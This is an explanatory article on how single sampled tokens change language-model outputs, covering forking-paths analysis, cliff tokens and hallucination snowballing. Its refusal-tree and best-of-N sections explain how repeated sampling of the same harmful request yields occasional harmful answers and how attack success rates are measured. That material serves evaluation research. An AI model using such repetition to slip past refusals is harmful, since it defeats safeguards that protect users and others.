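# How single-token choices change a language model's answers and refusals

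## How a model's answer is drawn token by token

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next, and the software around it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, and sometimes a single pick makes the difference. In an example from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), someone asks who the current British head of state is, and the model starts its reasoning with "The current year is". The answer may well be Queen Elizabeth if 2021 comes next, or King Charles if 2024 does.

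In one example from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had to add the distinct prime factors of 1,092. These are 2, 3, 7 and 13, which sum to 25. While writing out the factorisation, the model wrote a 7 where a 3 belonged, and its final answer was 22. It could still have reached the right answer until it wrote that 7, but most of the continuations the researchers sampled after it ended wrong.

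Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, but a model draws the tokens of a refusal at random, as it does for any other answer. It may therefore occasionally answer a request that it declines nearly every time, even when the request is unchanged.

### Tokens and the draw

Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the size of such a vocabulary on the order of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far (the prompt plus whatever the model has already written), the network computes a score z for each token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, where the probability of token v is exp(z_v) divided by the sum of exp(z_u) over all tokens u. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution.

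Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a game of darts. A line of length one is divided into pieces, one for each token, and each piece's length equals its token's probability. A dart lands at a random point on the line, and the token it hits is added to the text. The network then computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until a special token ends the reply. A token with a probability of 45% may have by far the longest piece, but the dart will still miss it 55% of the time.

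Most draws are almost certain to produce the top token. In seven small models solving mathematics problems, Ko and colleagues found that between 64% and 78% of tokens came from positions where the top token held more than 99% of the probability. The models drew a different token only about 2.5% to 5% of the time, which is still five to ten times in a 200-token reply. Most of these draws probably change only the wording. Bigelow and colleagues use the term "forking tokens" for the exceptions, where a plausible replacement greatly changes the final outcome.

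### Settings that change the draw

Temperature changes the distribution before the software draws a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one sharpens it, and a higher one flattens it. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, or temperature zero.

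At any temperature above zero, every token can still be drawn, which causes trouble in long texts. If the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at every step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, the chance of drawing none of them in 500 tokens is 0.97^500, less than one in a million. Once drawn, a bad token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. Developers therefore often truncate the distribution. Top-k truncation keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains that a fixed k can let in gibberish when the distribution is sharp and cut off good candidates when it is flat. Top-p truncation instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, commonly 0.9 to 0.95, so it keeps more tokens when the model is less certain.

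Outside users often cannot change these settings on the newest commercial models. Google ignores temperature, top-k and top-p in requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and says that later models will return an error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models. On OpenAI's developer forum, a reply in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* reports that the company's reasoning models allow no sampling settings, with a few exceptions. Outsiders who test such a model cannot request greedy decoding. A model may also draw many tokens before the first visible word of its answer. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users cannot switch off that model's "thinking", the working text that may precede an answer.

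### The probability of an answer

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that in several models' correct answers to mathematics and coding questions, the tokens had an average probability between 90% and 95%. If every token had a probability of exactly 93%, a 100-token answer would have a probability of 0.93^100, or about 0.07%. Uneven probabilities with the same average would make it even lower. So a model will rarely produce any one exact wording of that length, even when each token is very likely.

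Readers usually care more about the outcome of an answer, such as a "yes", than its exact wording, and many different texts can amount to a yes. The probability of a yes is the sum of the probabilities of those texts. The probabilities of all possible outcomes make up the prompt's outcome distribution. In practice there are far too many texts to add up, so researchers estimate the distribution by having the model answer many times and counting each outcome. The kind of outcome with the largest total probability is the modal behaviour.

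Greedy decoding can miss a model's most likely answer. Suppose the first token of a reply is A with probability 40%, B with 30% and C with 30%, and that replies starting with A always end in "yes" while replies starting with B or C always end in "no". Greedy decoding picks A and so gives "yes", but sampling gives "no" 60% of the time. Someone who ran this model at temperature zero would record the less likely answer, however many times they repeated the run.

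The most common behaviour depends on the settings. In this example, the share of yes rises from 40% to 47% at a temperature of 0.5 and passes one half near 0.4. Greedy decoding also may not produce the most probable complete text because, as Aboulalaâ points out, it picks each token without considering what can follow. If ten equally likely endings follow A, each complete text beginning with A has a probability of 4%. If one ending takes 90% of what follows B, that text has a probability of 27%, but greedy decoding never finds it because it starts with A.

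The probabilities of real first tokens can be more uneven than 40/30/30, and the choice among them may matter less. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on school mathematics problems. The most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, and the twentieth most likely had about 0.001%. When Kim and No forced the reply to begin with the twentieth token, the model still solved 85.4% of the problems, compared with 87.7% when it began with the top one. The choice of first token changed the text that followed, but mostly not whether the answer was right.

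### A refusal as a tree

The opening can matter much more when the request is harmful. Suppose that the first token begins a refusal in 97% of draws and compliance in the other 3%. Suppose also that 0.5% of replies that open as refusals later turn harmful, compared with 80% of those that open as compliance. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

| Opening of the reply | Share of replies | Share of these that turn harmful | Contribution |
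|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97% | 0.5% | 0.485% |
| Compliance | 3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.885% |

A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a second model, labels each answer as harmful or not. The harm probability is the chance that the judge labels one sampled answer to a given prompt harmful, here about 2.9%. More than four fifths of that probability comes from the 3% of replies that open with compliance. The modal behaviour is a refusal by a wide margin, and a greedy run also starts with a refusal if the most probable first token is a refusal opening, so neither reveals the 2.9% chance of harm.

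If the 97% belongs to a single token, top-p truncation at 0.95 keeps only that token and removes the compliance branch. The harm probability then falls to 0.5%, with everything else unchanged. A harm probability therefore depends on both the prompt and the sampling settings, and it is incomplete if quoted without the settings.

### Trying more than once

Now let someone send the same request N times and keep any harmful answer. Write p for the harm probability. One attempt stays harmless with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N stay harmless with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful answer is whatever remains:

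1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 2.885%, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is about 25% in ten tries and about 95% in a hundred. It reaches 50% at around 24 tries. Adding 2.9% ten times would give 29%, which is too high because it counts a run with two harmful answers twice. In the truncated version of the tree, with p at 0.5%, the chance in a hundred tries is still 39%.

The formula assumes that p is fixed and that each attempt starts fresh. It describes one prompt under one combination of settings. Prompts differ in p, and using their average p in the formula generally overestimates the result for the prompts as a group.

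Researchers usually report results over a set of harmful requests. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. ASR@N is the share for which at least one of N attempts does so. A request that yields one harmful answer in a hundred attempts therefore counts as a full success under ASR@100.

A comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) can be worthless if it leaves out N, the number of answers sampled per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older Meta model, in which one attack had an ASR of 89% and the other 31%. The the first attack's result was picked from 392 answers per request, sampled across 49 decoding settings, while the second attack had only one answer per request. A request with a 1%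 chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show that the first attack was the better method. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the sampling on the 7B and 13B versions of the model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature.

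The judge also makes errors. If it catches a share t of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the expected single-answer ASR is tp + f(1 − p) when all requests have the same harm probability p. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both produce harmful answers exactly half the time. A judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly can still give an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a hundred attempts, even when the model never produces anything harmful.

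### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same prompt can differ because of computing noise as well as the random draw. Servers group requests into batches whose size changes with the load. According to research from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted by Willison (2025), this variation in batch size is the main reason answers differ even at temperature zero.

Changing the prompt changes the next-token distributions themselves, and therefore p. Even a very small change can have this effect. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes a test on Qwen-3.5-4B in which researchers looked for inert words in school mathematics questions and suppressed one such word inside the model. The final answer changed in 23% of the questions treated this way. It went from wrong to right in 13.5% of the treated questions and from right to wrong in 4.6%.

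Best-of-N attacks make many attempts at the same request, usually altering the prompt a little each time, so their success can come from either random sampling or the changes in wording. To help separate the two effects, Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition without alterations. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an earlier study of attacks, repeating each one 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best purpose-built attack in the earlier study had reached 88%, with a different judge. Both figures probably overstate the danger, since some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, don't violate any reasonable reading of the companies' rules.

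## Measuring which tokens change the outcome

To learn whether a token choice changes the final answer, researchers have to put each candidate token in place, let the model finish the text many times and compare the answers. The next-token distribution alone does not show this, because a model may split its probability between two tokens that are two ways of writing the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's". Searching for uncertain positions wrongly flags this pair as a choice that matters.

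### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues introduced a procedure of this kind, Forking Paths Analysis, in 2024. They begin with one complete answer, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At every position, they list up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. For each token, they cut the base path off at that position, insert the token and have the model continue 30 times. A second, cheaper model then extracts the final answer from each finished text.

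The results give two outcome distributions for each position t. The first, o_{t,w}, holds the shares of the final answers when token w stands at position t. Let R(s) be a list with a 1 for the answer that continuation s ends in and a 0 for every other answer. Then

o_{t,w} = Σ_s p(s | base path before t, then w) × R(s)

The second, o_t, averages over the tokens that could stand at position t, weighted by their probabilities:

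o_t = Σ_w p(w | base path before t) × o_{t,w}

So o_t describes the possible outcomes just before the model draws token t, and o_{t,w} describes them just after it has drawn w. Suppose the model draws A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Suppose also that 90% of continuations after A end in "yes", compared with 20% after B. Before the draw, the share of "yes" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. Drawing A raises it to 90%, and drawing B lowers it to 20%.

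The first formula is exact when the sum runs over every possible continuation. With 30 sampled continuations, an unweighted count of the answers estimates the same quantity, because more probable texts are sampled more often. Bigelow and colleagues write that they also weighted each sampled text by its probability, which would count that probability twice. A few of the 30 texts could then determine the result, because a 100-token text with a probability of 95% per token is more than 200 times as probable as one with 90% per token.

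The second formula limits how much any single draw can change the outcome distribution. If a token has probability p, its own outcomes already make up a share p of o_t, so drawing it can shift at most 1 − p of the distribution. A token with a probability of 99% can change the share of any answer by at most one percentage point. Most tokens in the answers that Ko and colleagues examined had a probability of at least 99%. Large forks can occur only where the model is unsure of the next token, though uncertainty doesn't always produce one, as the "company" example shows.

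### An actress, a digit and a bracket

Bigelow and colleagues' main example comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require chaining several facts. As a first step towards the answer, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. When it started writing, its most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, at roughly 40%. Tunney remained the most common answer up to position 34, where the model had to name the actress. Greedy decoding put "Mia" there, and the outcome distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19, 1967. With "Robin" in the same place, the distribution was completely different. The model then made a second false claim, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, but its answer was already settled by that point.

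In this real case, greedy decoding missed the most common answer, and measuring confidence at the end of the text did not reveal the miss. When Bigelow and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its answer after the finished base path, it put nearly 100% of the probability on Mia Sara, and it also stated a confidence near 100% when asked for one. But when they had it answer the question 300 times from the start, Robin Tunney was the most common answer.

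Another fork was a single digit. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation whose correct result is 8.9 m/s², one of the four options. For the first digit of the result, it gave 9 a probability of 54% and 8 a probability of 29%. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote the 9, completed the number as 9.8 m/s², and chose the wrong option.

These two forks occur at words that give the answer, where a reader might expect them. But a school mathematics problem about energy use had two forks at opening brackets, which introduced details the answer did not need, such as a unit. After "weekly consumption", the most common final answer was $3,528 if a bracket came next and $504 if the sentence went on without one. The first is seven times the second, so the branches may differ in how the model handled days and weeks. Both are wrong, and the correct answer, 21, had been the most common outcome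 at the start but disappeared partway through. Bigelow and colleagues also report a fork between a space and a colon.

### Change points and survival

Bigelow and colleagues used two statistical tests, because examples picked by eye are poor evidence of how often forks occur. The first test looks for sudden jumps along the base path. They reduced each o_t to a single number, its L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) from the distribution at the start of the answer, which gave one line per answer. A program then fitted straight segments to the line, with breaks between them called change points, and estimated the probability that the line had no break, one break or more. The researchers counted an answer as having a change point when at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none.

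Reducing the distribution to a distance loses some information. If a model starts out evenly split between three answers, being certain of the first is the same distance from the start as being certain of the second, so a switch from one to the other would leave the line flat. The program also tended to find false breaks in answers where the line hardly moved. Bigelow and colleagues countered this by tuning one of the program's settings by hand and adding a little random noise to the line.

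A change point reflects only the path the model took. Suppose greedy decoding picks a token with a probability of 90%, and the other 10% belongs to a token that would have led to a different answer. The line will barely move, even though there was a real chance of another outcome. The second test, survival analysis, takes these alternatives into account. The hazard h(t) is the total probability of the alternative tokens at position t whose outcome distributions differ from that of the base path's token by more than a set distance. Bigelow and colleagues set this distance at 0.6, which means that with two possible answers, at least 42 percentage points of probability must move from one to the other.

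Survival is the chance of passing every position without drawing such an alternative. If the hazard is 2% at each of 100 tokens, survival at the end is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so small hazards can make a change of course likely somewhere in the text. In practice, the procedure tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, so the hazard at any position is either zero or at least 5%. Survival is also about 13% if 40 positions have a hazard of 5% and the other 60 have none.

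The preprint gives survival as one minus the product of the hazards, instead of the standard formula, the product of 1 − h(t). With hazards of 2%, the preprint's formula would give 98% after one token and 99.96% after two, so survival would rise as the text grew longer. But Bigelow and colleagues describe survival as falling, and their average values at the end of an answer are between 0.13 and 0.33. They probably used the standard formula, which fits these results.

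A second run leaves the base path at the first token that differs, usually a harmless one, and the hazards further along the base path then no longer apply to it. Survival is therefore not the chance that a second run gives the same answer.

### Results for GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues applied both tests to seven tasks, with about 30 items each.

| Task | What the model had to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival |
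|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
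| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

The simple average over the seven tasks is 29%, but the differences between tasks matter more. In CoinFlip, GPT-3.5's answer was settled from the first token. In LastLetter, many of the change points came where the model wrote out the answer itself, because the outcome had been open until then. These points count as forks by the definition, but they are much less surprising than a fork at a bracket in the middle of a calculation.

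In the story task, the outcome distributions rarely jumped. They more often shifted gradually from one ending to the other, with no single token determining the outcome.

The two tests can give very different results. In the CoinFlip row, no answer had a change point, yet mean survival was only 0.20. Across all tasks, the number of change points in an answer barely correlated with its survival. Low survival alone is therefore poor evidence that a model's answers are unstable.

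With 30 items per task, the percentages are rough. A result of 63% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 80%, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The study also used an old model, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in 2023. Cost kept the sample small. Testing one answer took about a million tokens, or $2, and the whole study cost about $500. The cost grows faster than the length of the answer, because a longer answer has more positions to test and each continuation is longer.

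### How much of the movement is noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate of an outcome distribution. If the true split between two answers is 50/50 at two neighbouring positions, the two estimates will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. A plot of such estimates looks jagged even when the true distribution stays the same. The typical difference falls to 5 points with 200 continuations and to about 2 with 1,000.

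In *Forking Fast* (August 2026), Bigelow, Zur and colleagues ran the analysis with 200 continuations for each candidate token on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and with 1,000 continuations per token on two questions. They used two open models with eight billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering. They tested every token in the first model's answers and every sentence in the second model's much longer answers. The data came to 1.77 billion tokens.

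With that many continuations, most of the jaggedness in the earlier plots disappeared, because it had come from using too few continuations. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, and a few sharp jumps remained between them. In places, a single token was enough to cause a jump.

The researchers also checked how sampling noise shrinks as batches grow. They divided the 1,000 continuations for each of the two questions into separate batches and compared the batches' outcome distributions using total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Pure sampling noise should fall with the square root of the batch size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on a logarithmic plot. The measured slope was −0.49, close to −0.5 as expected, since the batches were independent draws from the same model. The more important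 finding about the models is how smooth the curves became between the jumps.

Because of that smoothness, neighbouring positions mostly measure the same thing, so a method can use fewer continuations. *Forking Fast* first looks for jumps with an algorithm called PELT, which adds a break only if the break improves the fit by more than a set penalty. Between breaks, the method pools the answer counts of neighbouring positions, giving nearer positions more weight. It never pools across a break, because that would blur the jump. It chooses the penalty and the pooling width by setting aside a fifth of the continuations at a time and picking the values that best predict them.

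When the researchers measured every fourth token, smoothed estimates from 30 continuations per position were about as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from 100. At 100 continuations, smoothing no longer improved accuracy. In one example, sampling 20 continuations at every second token found the same forks as sampling 1,000 at every token, with 1% as many continuations. The researchers estimate that the method reduces the sampling needed by about fifteenfold in the flat stretches and fourfold if it must also locate forks accurately.

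The method does worst at the largest forks, which matter most. Smoothing brought no benefit for jumps of 15 percentage points, and for jumps of 20 points it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. Skipping too many positions can also make the method in effect miss a fork. With 30 continuations, the average error near a fork rose from 0.07 when the researchers measured every fourth token to 0.16 when they measured every sixteenth. The uncertainty ranges the method reports are also too narrow. Those meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time.

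These results come from two small models and questions with a handful of possible answers. An AI agent called Silico, from the company Goodfire, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The paper also reports a fault in a widely available change-point library, which can replace the user's measure of fit with a default one without warning, changing where it finds breaks.

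The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, describes an earlier method that saves computation by not testing every position. It uses a binary search to find "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the chance of a correct answer. The developers turned these tokens into training examples that favour the better choice at that one position. The search is certain to find all of them only if the chance of success moves more or less steadily in one direction. If the chance falls and then recovers within a passage, it can be similar at both ends, and the search may miss both changes.

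### Predicting the outcome from inside the model

A method that uses less compute might avoid generating continuations altogether. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, from which it derives the next-token distribution. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states could also be used to predict the model's eventual answer. They ran Forking Paths Analysis on ten algebra questions with Llama-3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, to predict the outcome distribution at each token.

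The probe's average error was 0.11, measured as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Always assigning all the probability to the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Some of the probe's success could have come from the text itself, since a reader can guess the result of a half-finished calculation. To check this, Zur and colleagues trained a second probe on the hidden states of a different model, Google's Gemma-2 2B, as it processed the same text. The second probe's error was 0.19, so another model could get most of the information from the text, but Llama's own hidden states contained some more.

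The test was easy in one respect, because the researchers judged each probe on tokens held out of its training, and neighbouring tokens in a text usually have nearly the same outcome distribution. Results from ten questions don't show that a single probe would work on new questions, which it would have to do before it could replace sampling.

In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They took the average difference between the model's hidden states for texts that ended in that answer and for texts that did not, and added it to the hidden states as the model wrote. In one question, a book that cost $25.00 sold for $25.75, a profit of 3%. At token 114 the model wrote "loss" and went on to answer "3% loss". Steering towards the correct answer often worked before that token and almost never after it. The success of steering correlated with the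 share of continuations that would have reached the correct answer anyway. The correlation was 0.57 in this example and averaged 0.64 over four examples. They chose all four because the model was unsure of the answer, so the results are weak evidence about texts in which it is confident from the start.

### How common forks are

*Forking Fast* gives the clearest count. Of its 100 questions, 35 had a jump of at least 15 percentage points between neighbouring measurements, and 21 had one of at least 20. The second figure is more reliable because chance is very unlikely to produce a 20-point jump with 200 continuations. It can occasionally produce a 15-point jump somewhere in a text of a hundred tokens or more if the model stays near 50/50 throughout.

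Ko and colleagues studied a larger sample but looked only for tokens that made a correct answer less likely. They had seven small models attempt 230 mathematics problems each, and ran 64 continuations from every token position to estimate the chance of a correct answer. A "cliff token" is one at which this estimate drops by more than 10 percentage points plus an allowance for sampling noise, so the smallest drop that counts is 18 points. Of the 1,610 answers, 358 (22%) contained at least one cliff token. Of those 358, almost half contained several, and about a third still ended in the correct answer.

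Part of that 22% must be noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the cliff tokens had a probability above 99% when the model sampled them. Such a token can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, so it cannot have caused an 18-point drop. The allowance for noise suits a test at a single position, but Ko and colleagues applied it at every token of every answer, which can produce many false alarms. If false alarms are equally common among all kinds of token, they make up about 70% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B and a third of those in Llama-3.1-8B.

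A further test with fresh continuations shows that many of the other cliffs are real. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers that contained a cliff token and restarted the model just before or just after the first one. On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the correct answer 60% of the time from just before the cliff token and 23% of the time from just after it. This model's cliffs also tend to occur where it could easily have chosen a different token. Tokens other than the model's top choice made up 5% of all its tokens but 53% of its cliff tokens.

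These studies suggest that when small models answer moderately difficult questions, about one answer in five contains a large fork. Even in those answers, most tokens don't change the outcome. The rate depends heavily on the question. A model that is certain of its answer from the start doesn't fork, and GPT-3.5's coin flips had no change points. The next section covers which sentences in a chain of reasoning matter more and why models get facts wrong.

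For larger models that reason at length, the evidence about single tokens is mostly anecdotal. The blog post *token level forking paths in reasoning traces some examples* describes three hand-picked cases from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. On an anatomy question, the model gave the word "anterior" a probability of only 14%. After it wrote that word and the correct fact that followed, its chance of a correct answer rose from about 30% to about 80%. The post estimates these chances from 20 continuations per token and does not claim to be rigorous.

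### What a 5% cutoff leaves out

Forking Paths Analysis tests only tokens with a probability of at least 5%. It needs some cutoff because testing the whole vocabulary at every position would take too much computation. The cutoff has little effect on estimates of which answer a model usually gives, since a token with a probability of 1% can account for at most 1% of the outcomes at that position. But over a text of 100 tokens, a model will probably draw at least one excluded token, even if their combined probability is only 1% at each position.

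The cutoff matters far more when the outcome of interest is rare. In the previous section's invented refusal example, 3% of replies open with compliance and 80% of those turn harmful. Forking Paths Analysis would skip the compliance opening and, if it rescaled the rest as top-p truncation does, would put the harm probability at 0.5% instead of 2.9%. Change-point detection would not help either, because drawing a refusal opening that has a probability of 97% can shift the outcome distribution by at most three points. That shift would be barely visible on a plot, even though it covers most of the harm.

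The number of continuations sets a second limit. If 1% of the continuations after a token turn harmful, a batch of 30 will contain no harmful text 74% of the time. For comparison, Bigelow and colleagues also generated 300 full answers from the start. Doing so avoids the cutoff and would produce about nine harmful replies in the invented example, but it would not show which token led to them, and it would probably miss an outcome with a probability of one in 10,000. To find branches that rare, researchers have to seek out unlikely tokens, as in the searches described in a later section.

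## Factual errors that begin with one token, and when they are corrected

A language model cannot delete a token after sampling it. Models learn from text that is mostly self-consistent, so the most likely next words usually fit what came before, including any mistake. In the HotpotQA example, GPT-3.5 named the wrong actress and then placed her in a film she was not in. A model that makes such an error may have learned the right name but sampled a wrong one by chance, in which case another attempt may well succeed. If it never learned the name, further attempts will mostly produce more wrong names.

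### Snowballing

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave an early account of how one hallucination leads to others. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that take several steps to work out: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's answers and 96% of GPT-4's, so both models nearly always gave a verdict before writing any working, then justified it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9,685). When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered no.

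In new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made in its justifications, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with the first word of their answers, and called the effect snowballing. The percentages may be somewhat inflated, because the checks covered only false claims and a model that leans towards "no" would reject many of them regardless of their content.

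Both models made about as many errors when sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as under greedy decoding, so the wrong first word was usually their most probable choice. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict helped much more. With that prompt, the models made no errors on the senator questions and erred on at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions. Current reasoning models write out their working by default, so an immediate wrong "yes" or "no" is less of a problem than it was in 2023.

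Next-token distributions also show traces of snowballing. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used answers in which annotators had marked the false or unsupported passages, typically six to eight tokens long. For four models, they computed the entropy at each token, which measures how widely the probability is spread across possible tokens. A randomly chosen first token of a marked passage has higher entropy than a randomly chosen token outside such passages nearly 80% of the time. For later tokens in a marked passage, the figure is only slightly above 50%, so the entropy there is about the same as outside marked passages.

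A detector that looks for uncertainty is therefore most likely to catch an error at the first wrong token. But the uncertainty there varied a lot between answers, and some of it may be unrelated to falsehood. Any specific detail, such as a name or a date, probably begins with an uncertain token, and Snel and Oh did not compare the first words of false and true details.

### True and false answers to the same prompt

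Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, looked for prompts where random sampling alone determines whether a model's answer is true or false. Akarlar wrote 61 prompts meant to provoke errors, had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, complete each one 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, and searched the completions for words that belong to right or wrong answers. A prompt counted as mixed if at least two completions were true and at least two were false, and 27 prompts (44%) met this criterion. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, the model named the right city, Naypyidaw, three times and Yangon 17 times.

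The 44% depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Thirteen of the 27 prompts came from a group of 14 that contained a false premise, such as that the Amazon flows through Europe. The model sometimes accepted the premise and sometimes disputed it. Of the 14 plain factual prompts, only four produced both correct and incorrect answers.

Akarlar then tried to switch the model between true and false answers. Akarlar took a true and a false completion of the same prompt, copied the hidden state at one of the model's 28 layers from one run into the other just after the first token, and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, copying a state from the false run turned a true answer false in 87.5% of trials. Copying in the other direction turned a false answer true in 33.3% of trials at best. Akarlar concludes that the model is easily led into false answers and hard to bring back to true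 ones.

The experiment is too small to support this firmly. Each rate comes from 24 trials on eight prompts, and both headline figures are the highest from any of the 28 layers. The averages over all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%. Repeats also gave quite different results. At the layer where corruption worked in 87.5% of trials, the same replacement in another part of the study worked in only 58.3%. Akarlar's figures for correction at that layer range from 12.5% to 33.3%.

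The comparison also lacks an important control, because Akarlar tested replacements from unrelated prompts in false runs but not in true ones. When Akarlar reran the prompts without replacing anything, the answer was true only 10.4% of the time, so any disturbance might push a true run back towards the model's usual wrong answer. The gap between 87.5% and 33.3% may simply reflect the choice of prompts that the model usually gets wrong.

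### When the right answer has several spellings

Greedy decoding can miss a model's most likely answer when that answer can begin with several different tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 24.4%, "C" 13.1% and "St" 11.5%. Each of these can begin an accepted name for the cathedral, and their probabilities add up to 49%. "Mos", which began a different answer, had a probability of 31.2%. Greedy decoding picked "Mos" because it was the most likely single token.

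Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce one of the three right openings 49% of the time and "Mos" 31% of the time. If each opening led to the answer it suggests, 20 samples grouped by meaning would include about ten right answers and six that began with "Mos". A lower temperature favours "Mos" because the right answer's probability is split among three openings. At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling. The squares for the right openings add up to 0.060 + 0.017 + 0.013 = 0.090, while the square for "Mos" is 0.097.

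Yeom and colleagues measured how often models answer wrongly despite assigning substantial probability to the right answer. For each question, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that can begin an accepted spelling of the right answer. They counted a "commitment failure" when this total was at least 20% but the greedy answer was wrong. They tested nine chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short questions each. Commitment failures made up 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, and the share rose with model size in both families.

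Most of these cases are weak evidence that the model knew the answer. In about 80% of them, greedy decoding picked a first token that can begin the right answer but then completed a different answer. For example, the model answered "Adam Levine" when the right answer was Adam Smith. The measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith, although all of it may have been for Adam Levine. The clearer cases, in which greedy decoding picked a first token that could not begin the right answer, made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers.

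Split spellings explain those clearer cases mainly in small models and in base models, which have had no instruction training. In the chat models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, nearly all of the right answer's probability was already on one token, but the wrong token was about 1.5 times as likely. The wrong token's average probability was 31% in the smallest Qwen chat model and 57% in the largest, whereas it stayed near 30% in base models of all sizes. Yeom and colleagues therefore attribute the increase to instruction training and not to size alone.

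In these large models, adding up the probabilities of the correct answer's spellings would not make it the most likely answer, but repeated sampling would often produce it. If the correct openings have a combined probability of 20%, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten samples at a temperature of 1 will start with one of them, though the rival answer would still be the most common. Yeom and colleagues used only greedy decoding, so they did not test this.

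### Replacing the first error

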